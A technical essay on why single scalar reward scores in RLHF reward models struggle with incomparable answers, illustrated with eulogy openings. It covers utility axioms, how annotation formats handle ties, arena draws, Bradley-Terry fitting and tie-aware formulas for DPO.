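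Suppose a developer decides after training that eulogies should contain fewer jokes. If each opening had separate scores for warmth and wit, the developer could give wit less weight. If A and B each have only a single score of 2, the developer has no wit score to adjust. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent can prepare for a change in the relative importance of its rewards if it receives them separately, but not if it receives only their total. The problem is smaller for a reward model when the change appears in the prompt. If the user writes in the prompt that the widow dreads jokes, the model can give B a lower score.

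The network may contain more information than it outputs. Its last layer multiplies each number in a long internal list by a weight and adds up the results. The lists for A and B can differ and still produce the same score if the weighted differences add up to zero. The inner layers may therefore distinguish a warm opening from a wry one even when the scores are identical. Whether they do in a particular model has to be tested. Either way, the standard recipe trains the policy only on the score.

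### Averages and the wish for variety

Training judges a policy by its expected reward, the average score of the answers it writes. With two openings, this is

J(policy) = p × r(A) + (1 − p) × r(B)

where p is the probability of writing A. If both openings score 2, a policy that always writes A has an expected reward of 2, and so does one that always writes B or one that tosses a coin. Changing the scores won't put the coin toss ahead of both of the others, because an average is never higher than the larger of the numbers that go into it.

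A developer whose model writes eulogies for thousands of families may not want them all to begin the same way, though this hardly matters to a family that needs only one. The developer's preference is between policies, so no score for a single opening can express it. The penalty for moving away from the reference model does preserve some variety, because it isn't a simple average of scores for individual openings. But it favors the reference model's mixture of openings, which may not be the one the developer wants.

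The same difficulty arises when the developer wants to be fair to different readers. Suppose one group cares only about warmth, so A is worth 1 to them and B is worth 0, and the values are reversed for another group. The developer ranks policies by their value to the worse-off group. Always writing A or always writing B gets 0, and an even mix gets 0.5. No pair of scores for A and B reproduces this ranking, even though it is complete and easy to understand.

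Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied rules that completely order policies by their averages on several reward functions, one for each objective. They proved that a single scalar reward, given step by step, can reproduce such an ordering only if some weighted sum of the original rewards also does. Except in trivial cases, this excludes rules that rank policies by their worst-performing objective, rules that count how many objectives reach a target, and rules that put one objective strictly before another.

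The last rule fails for policies, although a reader who puts warmth before wit caused no trouble earlier, when she was ranking single answers. Among policies, a strict priority for warmth means that the smallest drop in average warmth outweighs any gain in average wit. Adjusting the probabilities can make that drop as small as one likes, so no finite weight on warmth is large enough.

Skalse and Abate's theorem concerns complete orderings, in which a developer can rank every pair of policies, so it isn't evidence about incommensurability. One number can't represent their developer's ranking because that ranking isn't based on a simple average. A developer who wants variety could score whole sets of answers, but each number would then describe a set rather than a single answer.

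### The axioms behind a single scale

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s exactly when someone's preferences fit a scale of this kind. Their theorem deals with lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. A policy is a lottery over answers. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the four axioms for reinforcement learning:

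- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the chooser finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity.** If P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
- **Independence.** If P is at least as good as Q, this stays true when the chooser mixes each of them with the same third lottery in the same proportion, and if it holds after the mixing, it held before.
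- **Continuity.** If Q ranks between P and R, then some mix of P and R is exactly as good as Q.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function assigns each outcome a number so that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

The reader who can't rank A and B violates completeness. Bowling and colleagues point out that this axiom allows indifference, such as between an apple and a banana that would be equally satisfying, and that indifference is distinct from having no preference at all. A wish for variety violates independence. If A and B are equal, independence requires that they stay equal when each is mixed half and half with B. Mixing A with B gives an even mix of the two, and mixing B with itself gives B, so the even mix can't be better than B.

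The theorem also exposes an assumption in the standard recipe. The distances between Bradley-Terry scores come from how often annotators choose one answer over another, but training uses those distances to weigh risks. For example, an even chance of an answer scoring 3 or one scoring 0 averages 1.5, so it counts as better than a certain answer scoring 1. Annotators compare only individual answers, not lotteries like this one, so their choices don't show whether they agree.

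"Utility theory without the completeness axiom" (Robert Aumann, 1962) drops the first axiom and shows that, under suitable conditions, some utility function still gives the higher number to the better option whenever one is better. But an option can now have a higher number without being better. The scores 0, 0.6 and 1.2 for A, B and A+ are an example. They correctly rank A+ above A, but they also rank B above A and A+ above B, although neither option in those pairs is better.

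That guarantee means no available answer is better than the one with the highest score, because a better answer would have a higher score. So a designer who only wants an answer that no other answer beats can get one from a suitable scalar score. The choice between A+ and B+ will be arbitrary, but not bad.

To remove the false rankings, one needs several utility functions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok did this in "Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom" (2004), and *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) credits them with conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. In their representation there is a set U of utility functions, and

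P is at least as good as Q exactly when, for every u in U, the expected value of u is at least as high under P as under Q

The two columns of numbers for the four openings form such a set, with each column as one function. If the two functions order a pair of openings differently, that pair stays unranked.

A set of utility functions still can't represent a preference for variety, because each function scores a mix of answers as the average of their scores. An even mix of A and B can therefore never score higher than both A and B. Giving up completeness allows for pairs of answers that can't be ranked, but a developer who values variety has to give up independence as well.

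A system that assumes complete preferences can misinterpret people whose preferences are incomplete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers someone who must choose between two options she finds incomparable. If asked again later, she may choose the other one. The system will interpret this reversal as irrational, although she has made no mistake.

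### The dispute over scalar reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning have argued about scalar reward for years, mostly with robots and game-playing programs in mind, but they have often been answering different questions.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Its main example is AlphaZero, which developed sophisticated strategies in Go, chess and shogi by receiving +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing and nothing in between. The paper distinguishes this proposal from the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of its four authors, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Only Sutton's hypothesis bears directly on the eulogies, because a program could become highly capable by maximising a number that misrepresents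 how people compare two speeches.

Silver and colleagues claim that a scalar reward can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums can't select every sensible compromise. Suppose one opening scores 10 for warmth and 0 for wit, a second scores 0 for warmth and 10 for wit, and a third scores 4 for each. A family might well prefer the third, but no choice of weights ranks it first. If the weights add up to 1, its total is always 4, while at least one of the others gets 5 or more.

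This is a sound objection to adding up separate rewards, but it doesn't apply to a trained reward model. A network that reads the whole opening can learn to give the balanced one the highest score, because it isn't limited to weighted sums of warmth and wit. Vamplew and colleagues also note that a scalar value can't represent an ordering with strict priorities, which is true when the qualities vary continuously or when the ordering covers lotteries. For a finite list of answers, scoring each answer by how many others are worse preserves the ordering.

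Their argument about generality is stronger. A scalar reward is a list of rewards with only one entry, so a method that handles lists of any length is more general than one that handles only scalars. This contradicts Silver and colleagues, who dismiss multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases.

Bowling and colleagues prove that the reward hypothesis holds for a reward computed from the agent's latest experience if and only if the agent's goals satisfy the four axioms and a fifth about how preferences carry over from one moment to the next. The fifth matters less here, because the four are enough when the reward can depend on the whole history, and a reward model reads the entire answer before scoring it. The reader of the eulogies doesn't have complete preferences, so by this theorem the hypothesis doesn't hold for her.

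They usually reply to apparent counterexamples by identifying the axiom that the goal violates. In one of their cases, the goal is to maximise one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit. For the eulogies, a developer might want as much wit as possible, provided that average warmth is at least 2. The two columns of numbers above can represent warmth and wit, and we can add an opening M with 2 of each. The developer prefers M to B, because B's warmth is only 1. Mixing each of them half and half with A reverses this preference, which violates the independence axiom. Both mixes are warm enough, but the mix of B and A has an average warmth of 2 and an average wit of 2, while the mix of M and A has a warmth of 2.5 and a wit of only 1.5.

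The theorem does not show whether the developer's goal is defective or the independence axiom is too strict. The goal looks reasonable for a developer who cares about the whole run of eulogies, and independence is hard to defend there as a rule that everyone must follow. Completeness is even harder to defend as a requirement. Drago and colleagues cite Aumann's argument that forcing a choice on someone who can't decide violates her rationality, and they add that von Neumann and Morgenstern questioned completeness.

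Skalse and Abate point out that a reward can express a task in different senses, which may be the main source of the disagreement. If the task is only to produce one particular policy that is fixed and doesn't randomise, some scalar reward always makes that policy optimal. For example, a developer who wants the model to always write A can give A the highest score. Skalse and Abate consider this test too easy, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the imperfect ones that training might produce. This standard is better for language models because their training stops well short of any optimum, but scalar rewards fail it more often.

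Tan and colleagues take incomplete preferences most seriously. They describe someone choosing between life in a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedoms. They cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. They consider a utility function at best an approximation, and think learning rewards from people is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against one another. They propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person first evaluates the options on each value separately, then combines the evaluations where she can, leaving some pairs of options unranked, and finally decides.

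Tan and colleagues also accept that scalar rewards are popular for a good reason, since they compress someone's comparisons into something a developer can use. A complete list of those comparisons would avoid every false ranking, but it would take up an enormous amount of space and give almost no guidance on a new prompt. They want any replacement for scalar rewards to be comparably compact. Two numbers per answer would be compact enough, but the developer would still need a rule for training the policy on pairs of answers that the two numbers rank differently.

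## Asking annotators about answers that are hard to rank

The reader of the eulogies judges every pair of openings, and sometimes decides that neither is better. Real annotators usually answer one question about each pair by choosing from the options the developer provides, which don't always include "neither is better."

### What each format can record

The simplest format makes the annotator choose one of two answers. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) lists three ways someone might come to choose a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. She may prefer Lisbon. She may find the cities incommensurable and pick Lisbon arbitrarily. Or she may be unable to rank them at first and then form a preference by thinking for longer. In all three cases, the developer's record shows only that she chose Lisbon.

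Graded scales also ask how much better one answer is. Lambert describes a 5-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an 8-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no middle option. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lets people enter any number between 0 and 1. Such scales help when the annotator has a preference, but an annotator who is torn enters the same middling value as one who finds the answers interchangeable. Anthropic reduced its eight grades to a binary label before training the reward model, and Lambert notes that others have done the same.

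A tie button lets an annotator decline to name a winner, but it doesn't record why. Drago and colleagues propose replacing it with two buttons. They follow the economists Eliaz and Ok (2006) in allowing four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or none of these holds.

Annotators can also rank many answers at once. If an annotator ties A and B and ranks A+ above A, she has also ranked A+ above B, whether or not she thinks it is better. A ranking with ties always fits on a single scale because annotators who tie A and B cannot report the small improvement test result that A+ is better than A but not better than B.

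The table compares what an annotator would enter for two paraphrases of A, which are exactly equal, with what the reader would enter for A and B.

| Format | Two paraphrases of A | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Either one | Either one |
| 8-point scale | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |
| 5-point scale | 3 | 3 |
| Tie button | Tie | Tie |
| Ranking with ties | Same place | Same place |
| Forced choice, many annotators | About half each | About half each |
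| "Equal" and "incomparable" buttons | Equal | Incomparable |

Only the last format separates the pairs with a single question, and it works only if annotators understand the difference between the buttons.

### What developers did with ties

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. The system stored "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and left the incomparable pairs out of the data.

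The instructions show that "incomparable" meant something much narrower here than in philosophy. Contractors were to click "tie" if the clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. In a task about balancing a pendulum, they were told to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen over and many "can't tells" where it was off the screen. Throwing out a clip that shows nothing loses very little information. The same rule applied to eulogies would throw out the pairs that careful readers find hardest to judge, along with those that careless readers didn't follow.

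Christiano and colleagues also decided in advance how some hard cases should be ranked. Contractors judged a hopping robot by how far it moved to the right, and considered its height only if two robots had moved about equally far. A developer could likewise tell annotators to prioritize warmth over wit. This would produce fewer ties, but the rankings would partly reflect the developer's preferences.

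To train InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt. The labeling interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but the developers dropped the ties when they trained the reward model. Nine answers make 36 pairs, so a contractor who sorted them into three groups of three would have reported 9 ties, and the reward model would have trained on the other 27 pairs.

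Under the instructions for the final evaluations, if two answers are similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, the contractor should consider which is more likely to hurt someone. If the task doesn't make this clear, the contractor should mark a tie. So a tie could mean that two answers were about equally good or that their faults were hard to weigh against each other.

Ouyang and colleagues report that their training contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which they consider quite high. Many of the pairs could still have been hard to rank. Suppose, ignoring ties, that contractors always agreed on clear pairs and chose at random on the rest. Two random choices match half the time, so about 55% of the pairs would have to be hard to produce that rate. Contractors may also disagree because of carelessness or differences in taste, and the agreement rate doesn't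 show how much each cause contributes.

Current practice is harder to document. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human datasets released for models are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Many smaller teams use judgments from other language models instead of human data. According to Benavoli and colleagues, developers still generally force annotators to pick a winner. The main public records that include ties come from websites where users vote on models.

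### What a draw means in arena voting

On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a user types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and either picks a winner or declares a draw. Rating systems for such votes work much like those in chess, where a draw moves the two players' ratings closer together. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned whether a draw shows that two models are equally able. They studied three public datasets, with about 106,000 votes on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web, and 30,000 on models that read images. In each dataset, between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws.

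They replayed the votes in order and predicted each outcome from the ratings at that point. Then they repeated this without updating the ratings after draws, though they still predicted draws as outcomes. Averaged over the datasets, skipping these updates improved the prediction accuracy of all four rating systems they tried, by a relative 0.5% to 3%. On the image votes alone, the accuracy of Elo, the chess rating system, rose from 42.8% to 45.1%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come just from using fewer votes.

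Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference to how often they drew, except that draws were slightly less common in the tenth of pairings with the largest gaps.

These results are about models, so they don't show that voters were wrong about the answers. If two models both name the correct capital of France, a draw is the right verdict on that question, even if one model is far better overall. A reward model scores answers, so it could learn something correct from a vote that makes the ratings of models less accurate.

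For the eulogies, Tang and colleagues' more important finding is that the most subjective questions were more likely to end with a winner. One might have expected many draws on creative tasks if voters used the draw button whenever they couldn't rank two answers. Tang and colleagues suggest that creative tasks provoke stronger reactions, which would mean that pairs like A and B are less common than philosophers' examples imply. Another possibility is that torn voters pick a winner anyway, because "draw" sounds like "equally good". We can't tell from the votes which explanation is right, and a designer shouldn't assume that arena draws identify incommensurable answers.

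### Why an even split is ambiguous

A developer who distrusts the tie button could collect several forced votes on each pair and treat an even split as a tie, but a few votes can't reliably identify ties this way. If every annotator chooses between A and B by tossing a coin, three votes always produce a majority and are unanimous a quarter of the time. A developer who keeps only unanimous pairs to reduce noise would therefore keep a quarter of these ties and record each as a clear preference. Four votes split evenly only 37.5% of the time, because 6 of the 16 equally likely sequences contain two votes for each side.

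More votes help slowly. The margin of error for a share near one half is about

1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

where n is the number of votes and the margin covers the truth about 95% of the time. With 25 votes per pair, the number in the Infinity-Chat dataset, the margin is about 20 percentage points. A vote of 13 to 12 is then compatible with a true share for A anywhere from about 32% to 72%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that range covers reward gaps from 0.75 in B's favor to 0.94 in A's favor. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 385 votes on a single pair.

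Even unlimited votes between A and B wouldn't reveal the cause of an exact 50% split. It could come from readers who find the answers exactly equal and choose at random, readers who find them incommensurable and choose at random, or two camps with opposite tastes. The table shows what forced choices would look like in each case if everyone notices the repair that turns A into A+.

| Who is voting | Votes for A over B | Same reader gives the same answer twice | Votes for A+ over B |
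|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who find A and B exactly equal | 50% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Readers who can't rank them and toss a coin | 50% | 50% | About 50% |
| Two opposed camps of equal size | 50% | Nearly 100% | About 50% |

So the developer needs two more measurements, one that repeats the question to the same people and one that improves an answer. Both have flaws. When asked again, people may remember their earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make people who chose at random look as if they had a real preference. Leaving several days between the two questions and swapping the order of the answers would reduce this problem.

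### How forced answers make a rational reader look irrational

Benavoli and colleagues argue that forced choice does damage beyond losing information. In their model, a person judges options by two utilities and has no fixed trade-off between them. When she has to choose, she weights the first by w and the second by 1 − w, and w varies somewhat from one choice to the next.

As an example, suppose the two scores given earlier to each opening measure warmth and wit. A scores 3 for warmth and 1 for wit, A+ scores 4 and 2, and B scores 1 and 3. For simplicity, suppose also that w is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

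- A+ beats A at every weight because it is higher on both qualities.
- A beats B when w is above 1/2, which happens half the time.
- A+ beats B when w is above 1/4, which happens three quarters of the time.

So she can reverse her choice between A and B without making a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues show that when w varies only a little, her answers look approximately like those of someone with a single utility who makes random mistakes. These apparent mistakes are largest where the two qualities conflict. Their size is proportional to the difference between the gap in warmth and the gap in wit, which is 0 for A+ and A and 4 for A and B. The usual Bradley-Terry formula assumes equal noise on every pair, so it cannot represent this pattern.

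Benavoli and colleagues draw a larger conclusion from a game in which an AI assistant learns a person's preferences and then either acts on its own or lets her decide. If the assistant is certain of her utility and believes that she makes mistakes, it never gains by deferring to her. Forcing a rational person to choose between options she can't compare leads the assistant to both of these beliefs about her. If she can instead report that the options are incomparable, deferring to her is never worse than acting alone. They therefore call the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start".

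That conclusion rests on the extreme assumption that the assistant has no uncertainty, and reward models in the standard recipe don't choose whether to defer to anyone. The earlier step, that forced choices can make indecision look like error, requires only that a person's weights shift. Some people's weights may not, though. A reader who settles every hard pair by choosing the warmer answer will never reverse herself, so forced choices will record a firm preference that she doesn't have, even if she is asked about the same pairs again.

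### Turning the small improvement test into a protocol

A developer can run the small improvement test with ordinary comparisons if annotators can answer "neither is better". The developer finds two answers, A and B, that an annotator can't rank, then fixes a small flaw in A to make A+. The same annotator compares A with B, A+ with A, and A+ with B, on separate occasions and with other tasks in between.

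The second comparison checks whether the edit improved A. If the annotator doesn't prefer A+ to A, the edit failed and the third comparison, between A+ and B, is uninformative. If she does prefer A+ to A, answering "neither" in the third comparison is evidence against A and B being exactly equal, while choosing A+ doesn't by itself settle whether they are. Improving B and repeating the last two comparisons guards against a result that depends on one particular edit.

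An annotator who can't detect small differences between unlike texts would give the same answers. Benavoli and colleagues treat this as a separate case, in which a person has a single utility but reports no winner whenever the difference is below a threshold. A developer can test for it by adding a further repair, A++, that the annotator clearly prefers to A+. If one threshold applies to all her comparisons, B can't be tied with all three versions of A. But her threshold may be higher for texts that are very different from each other, so the developer may have to keep repairing A until the improvement is too large to overlook.

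A forced-choice version can also test the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose A+ beats A 95% of the time, and ten readers compare it with B. If the formula is right and A and B have equal scores, at least nine readers will choose A+ about 91% of the time. If the readers choose at random, that will happen about 1% of the time. Ten votes can therefore distinguish these cases, although ten votes on A and B alone would provide very little evidence. Two opposed camps would also split on A+ and B, so the developer would still have to ask some readers twice to rule that out.

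Economists also have trouble telling indifference from indecision in people's choices. Their experiments on incomplete preferences, such as Cettolin and Riedl's, don't show how often annotators are undecided between language-model answers.

### Whether annotators can use an "incommensurable" label

The protocol needs at least three judgments per pair, so a label that annotators could apply directly would take much less work. Wang accepts the small improvement test but doubts that such a label would work. Annotators would have to reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference and uncertainty, and Wang thinks this takes conceptual training that developers can't give to a whole population. Developers could hire a small group of experts, but then the data would represent only the experts, and the choice of values would lose democratic legitimacy.

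Drago and colleagues argue for offering the label. When an expert declines to choose between two driving routes because one is faster and the other is safer, the developer learns where those two objectives conflict. Current methods discard that answer. They acknowledge that people also decline to choose because the request is ambiguous or information is missing, and that practical systems don't separate these reasons from a real conflict. Their own work covers only real conflicts, and it assumes that the developer knows which objectives matter and tells the annotators what they are.

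Naming the objectives makes the question easier. Most people can probably say whether A is warmer and B is wittier without any training in value theory. But each opening can be better in one respect without the two being incommensurable. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better in some respect, yet the choice is easy. Annotators who mark every conflict between objectives as "incomparable" will therefore use the label far too often. To mark only the conflicts they can't resolve, they would need the judgment that Wang doubts they have.

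Wang's doubt is based on the difficulty of the concept, not on a test of annotators, so it may be too pessimistic. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors separate "tie" and "can't tell" buttons with two sentences of explanation, but the contractors were distinguishing similar clips from confusing ones, which is easier. A developer could avoid the technical term by asking the annotator whether either answer is better overall. If neither is, the developer could ask whether she would be just as happy with either one or found them hard to weigh against each other. The annotator could also say that she needs more information.

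The developer could then run the full protocol on a sample to see whether what annotators say about a tie predicts what they choose after a small repair. If the annotators who say "just as happy with either" usually switch to the repaired answer, and those who found the answers hard to weigh usually don't, the developer can use the question alone on the rest of the data. A sample of about 400 tied pairs would also show what share of ties remain ties after a small repair, to within about 5 percentage points.

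## Fitting a score to ties and split votes

What the fitting step does with a pair that nobody can rank depends on how the developer enters that pair in the data.

Let q be the share of votes for A over B, and let P be the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to that choice at the current reward gap. The average loss per vote is

L = −q ln P − (1 − q) ln(1 − P)

The slope of this loss with respect to the gap is P − q, so training raises A's score relative to B's when P is below q and lowers it when P is above q. The loss is lowest when P equals q, at a gap of ln(q / (1 − q)). This gap is 2.94 for a 95% share and 0 for an even split. A tie entered as half a vote for each answer works like an even split, so it pulls the two scores together.

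When an annotator must choose between two answers and there is only one vote, q, the share of votes for the chosen answer, is 1, and no finite score gap minimizes the loss. The slope of the loss is −0.5 at a gap of 0 and −0.05 at a gap of 3, and it never reaches zero. If the annotator chooses between two paraphrases by tossing a coin, the loss keeps falling as the chosen paraphrase's score rises relative to the other's.

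In practice, the gap between the two scores stays finite because training ends and all the scores come from one network. If annotators choose at random between warm and wry openings for many prompts, the training updates for and against each tone mostly cancel. But a large network can also fit each vote through incidental details of wording. If those details don't recur often enough for their effects to cancel, chance determines which of two equally good answers scores higher.

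Dropping ties avoids the push but also removes the pull toward zero. The choice may matter little in simple settings. *RENEW* (2026) studied models that learn to predict how small puzzle environments behave, and compared dropping ties with entering them as half votes. On the puzzle game Sokoban, half votes lowered a baseline method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the new method's from 0.078 to 0.085, and the margins of error overlapped. An automatic judge declared those ties when two predictions had identical errors, so the tied predictions were equal by its measure, which is harder to establish for the eulogies.

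### The best fit to the three openings

Suppose people prefer A+ to A 95% of the time, split evenly between A and B, and prefer A+ to B 55% of the time. If the developer collects the same number of votes on each pair and trains on all of them, the loss is lowest when A scores 0, B scores 0.60 and A+ scores 1.42.

| Comparison | Share of votes | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 80.5% |
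| A over B | 50% | 35.5% |
| A+ over B | 55% | 69.5% |

The model now predicts that B beats A nearly two-thirds of the time and that A+ beats B more than two-thirds of the time. The annotators split evenly on one of these pairs and almost evenly on the other. More votes wouldn't help, since a million on each pair would give the same scores.

If A and B had equal scores, the model would have to predict that A+ beats both equally often. The fit instead raises B's score toward A+'s, and its predictions are off by 14.5 percentage points on every pair. Replacing the logistic curve doesn't remove this conflict as long as the predicted choice depends only on the gap between scores.

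This problem would not show up in most preference datasets. If nobody compares A+ with B, the developer can fit the other two results perfectly by giving A and B a score of 0 and A+ a score of 2.94. The training loss is then as low as possible, but the model predicts that A+ would beat B 95% of the time, which is 40 percentage points too high.

### Using the misfit as a diagnostic

A developer who does have all three comparisons can test for the conflict without training a network. The test converts each share into log odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), and adds them around the loop from A+ to A, from A to B, and from B back to A+:

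2.94 + 0 − 0.20 = 2.74

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each term is a reward gap, and the gaps around a loop add up to zero. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, call the total computed from the votes the cycle sum and point out that no scalar reward can match the votes when it isn't zero. In their example, three answers beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, each by a two-thirds majority, which gives a cycle sum of 2.08. The eulogies have a larger cycle sum, but a developer who looked only for circular majorities would miss the problem, because A+ beats both of the others, which tie with each other.

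Random variation also produces nonzero sums. With n votes on each pair, the standard error of the cycle sum is roughly the square root of the total of 1 / (n × q × (1 − q)) over the three pairs. For the eulogies, 100 votes per pair give a standard error of about 0.54, so a sum of 2.74 is very unlikely to be noise. With 20 votes per pair, A+ could easily beat A every time, which would make the log odds infinite.

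Pooling a few votes from each of many prompts saves money, but it can create the pattern artificially. If A is far better than B on half the prompts and far worse on the other half, small improvements to A will hardly change the pooled result against B. This can happen even when a scalar model could fit every prompt perfectly.

A large cycle sum rules out a single scale with the same amount of noise on every pair. It doesn't establish that readers find A and B incommensurable, because the same shares can come from opposed camps of readers, or from readers who have an exact scale but make more mistakes when two texts are very different. The test is most useful for finding prompts that need the repeated questions and further repairs described earlier.

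### Two formulas that include ties

Developers can also extend the Bradley-Terry model to predict ties as well as wins. The two classic extensions, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970), each add a parameter ν that sets how common ties are. Below, d is the reward gap r(A) − r(B).

Rao and Kupper reasoned that judges can't detect very small differences, so they report a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. Their formula is

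P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + ν exp(−d))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + ν exp(d))

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson wanted the odds of A winning against B winning to stay the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. His formula is

P(A wins) = exp(d/2) / D

P(B wins) = exp(−d/2) / D

P(tie) = 2ν / D

where D = exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set ν to 3 in the first formula and 1 in the second, so that equal answers tie half the time in both. With those values, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives these predictions:

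| Formula | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% |

The two look similar, but a developer can safely throw ties away under only one of them. The next table shows the gap a developer would estimate from unlimited votes if the true gap were 1.

| Treatment of ties | Annotators follow Rao-Kupper | Annotators follow Davidson |
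|---|---|---|
| Drop them and fit Bradley-Terry | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Enter half a vote for each answer and fit Bradley-Terry | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Fit the matching formula | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Dropping ties wastes data but leaves the scores correct if annotators follow Davidson's formula. If they follow Rao and Kupper's, it exaggerates the gap between scores by almost half. Counting a tie as half a vote for each answer shrinks the gap under either formula. A developer therefore needs some tie labels, if only to check which formula fits better.

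Both formulas assume that every answer has a position on one scale and that ties happen when two positions are close. With a large enough ν, they can fit the three openings by placing B halfway between A and A+. They cannot fit all four openings once B+ is added, for the same reason that a fixed threshold could not. Suppose readers choose A+ over A 95% of the time, choose B+ over B equally often, and report ties whenever they compare a warm opening with a wry one. On a single scale, either A+ scores above B or B+ scores above A by at least the average of the two improvements. Whatever the value of ν, both formulas therefore predict at least a 95% chance of a winner for that pair, but readers report a tie. Drago and colleagues avoid this problem by adding objectives, and their model reduces to Davidson's formula when there is only one objective and no "incomparable" label.

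### How forced choices shrink clear preferences

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what a Bradley-Terry model learns when annotators would like to report ties but have to name a winner. They assume that annotators follow the Rao-Kupper formula and toss a fair coin whenever they would have reported a tie. With unlimited data,

learned gap = true gap + ln[(2ν + (1 + ν²) exp(−true gap)) / (1 + ν² + 2ν exp(−true gap))]

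The added term is the bias. It always has the opposite sign to the true gap, so the learned gap is too small, by at most ln((1 + ν²) / 2ν). For ν = 3 and a true gap of 1, the learned gap is 0.77, the same as with half votes. For ν = 5 and a true gap of 3, the learned gap is 2.15.

The bias is zero for equal answers and never reverses a ranking, so the theorem is about understated preferences between answers of different quality. Forced choices harm tied pairs because each pair gets few votes, and this problem disappears under the theorem's assumption of unlimited data.

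Liu and colleagues propose a correction for data without tie labels. At each training step, their algorithm treats the network's current gap as the learned gap, solves the equation above for the true gap, and puts that value into the Bradley-Terry loss. As written, the algorithm seems to correct in the wrong direction. When the true gap is 1 and ν = 3, annotators choose A 68% of the time, and the loss is lowest when the value put into it is 0.77. The network's own gap is then the shrunken version of 0.77, or about 0.58, which is further from 1 than the 0.77 it would learn without the correction. To recover 1, the algorithm would have to add the bias to the network's gap instead of subtracting it.

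They tested the method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats an answer as having a high score if the policy makes it more likely than the reference model does. The correction raised a very small model's accuracy in predicting preferences from 53.3% to 60.4%. With a larger model, two language-model judges preferred the corrected version's answers to those of ordinary DPO in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons that had a winner. These gains may be real, but they are weak support for the theory if the correction works against it. The method also changes how much each pair influences training, which could improve results for reasons unrelated to the theory.

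Another experiment used two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, to judge whether pairs of answers in a public dataset from Anthropic were equally good. Llama labeled 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties and Qwen labeled 3,553, so the number of ties depended heavily on the labeler. Liu and colleagues then trained models on mixtures with different proportions of ties. A version of DPO using the Rao-Kupper formula did better against ordinary DPO as the proportion of ties rose, and it won clearly when the data contained only ties. Ordinary DPO was easy to beat in that last comparison, because it was learning from winners that the labeler considered no better than the losers. Liu and colleagues describe the lack of human tie labels as their main limitation.

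### What training without ties does to tied pairs

Chen and colleagues also built both tie formulas into DPO, using ties they constructed themselves. For translation, they had a language model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric. They used the best and worst translations as a pair with a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summarisation, they took the scores from a first round of DPO and treated the pair with the smallest score gap for each prompt as tied.

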